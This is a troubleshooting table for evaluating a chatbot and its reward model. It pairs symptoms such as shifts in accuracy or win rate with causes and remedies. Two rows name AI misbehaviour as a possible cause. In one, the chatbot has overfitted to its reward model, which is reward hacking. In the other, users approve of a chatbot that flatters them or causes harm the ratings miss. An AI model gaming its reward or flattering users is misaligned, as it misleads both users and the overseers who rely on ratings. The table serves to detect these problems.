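| The average improves but one task gets worse | Large tasks dominate the average, or the task has too few test pairs | Score at least 323 fresh pairs from that task |
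| The gain is no larger than the difference in a null test | Random variation in sampling or training | Retrain both versions several times |
| Accuracy is high on held-back logged prompts and low on outside prompts | The log lacks those tasks, or paid writers phrase prompts differently | Commission prompts for a task that the log contains |
| The reward model's win rate rises on user traffic and falls on another source | The chatbot has overfitted to the reward model | Have people judge a few hundred pairs from each source |
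| Accuracy drops suddenly on the newest batch | New tasks, new responses or new instructions for annotators | Reweight to the old mix, then judge old prompts with new responses |
| Users approve but expert testers are uneasy | Flattery, or harm that ratings don't capture | Delay the release and test for the behaviour that worries the experts |
| A task's share of traffic falls after a release | People are giving up on the task, or other tasks are growing | Count the people asking, and compare their return rates between arms |
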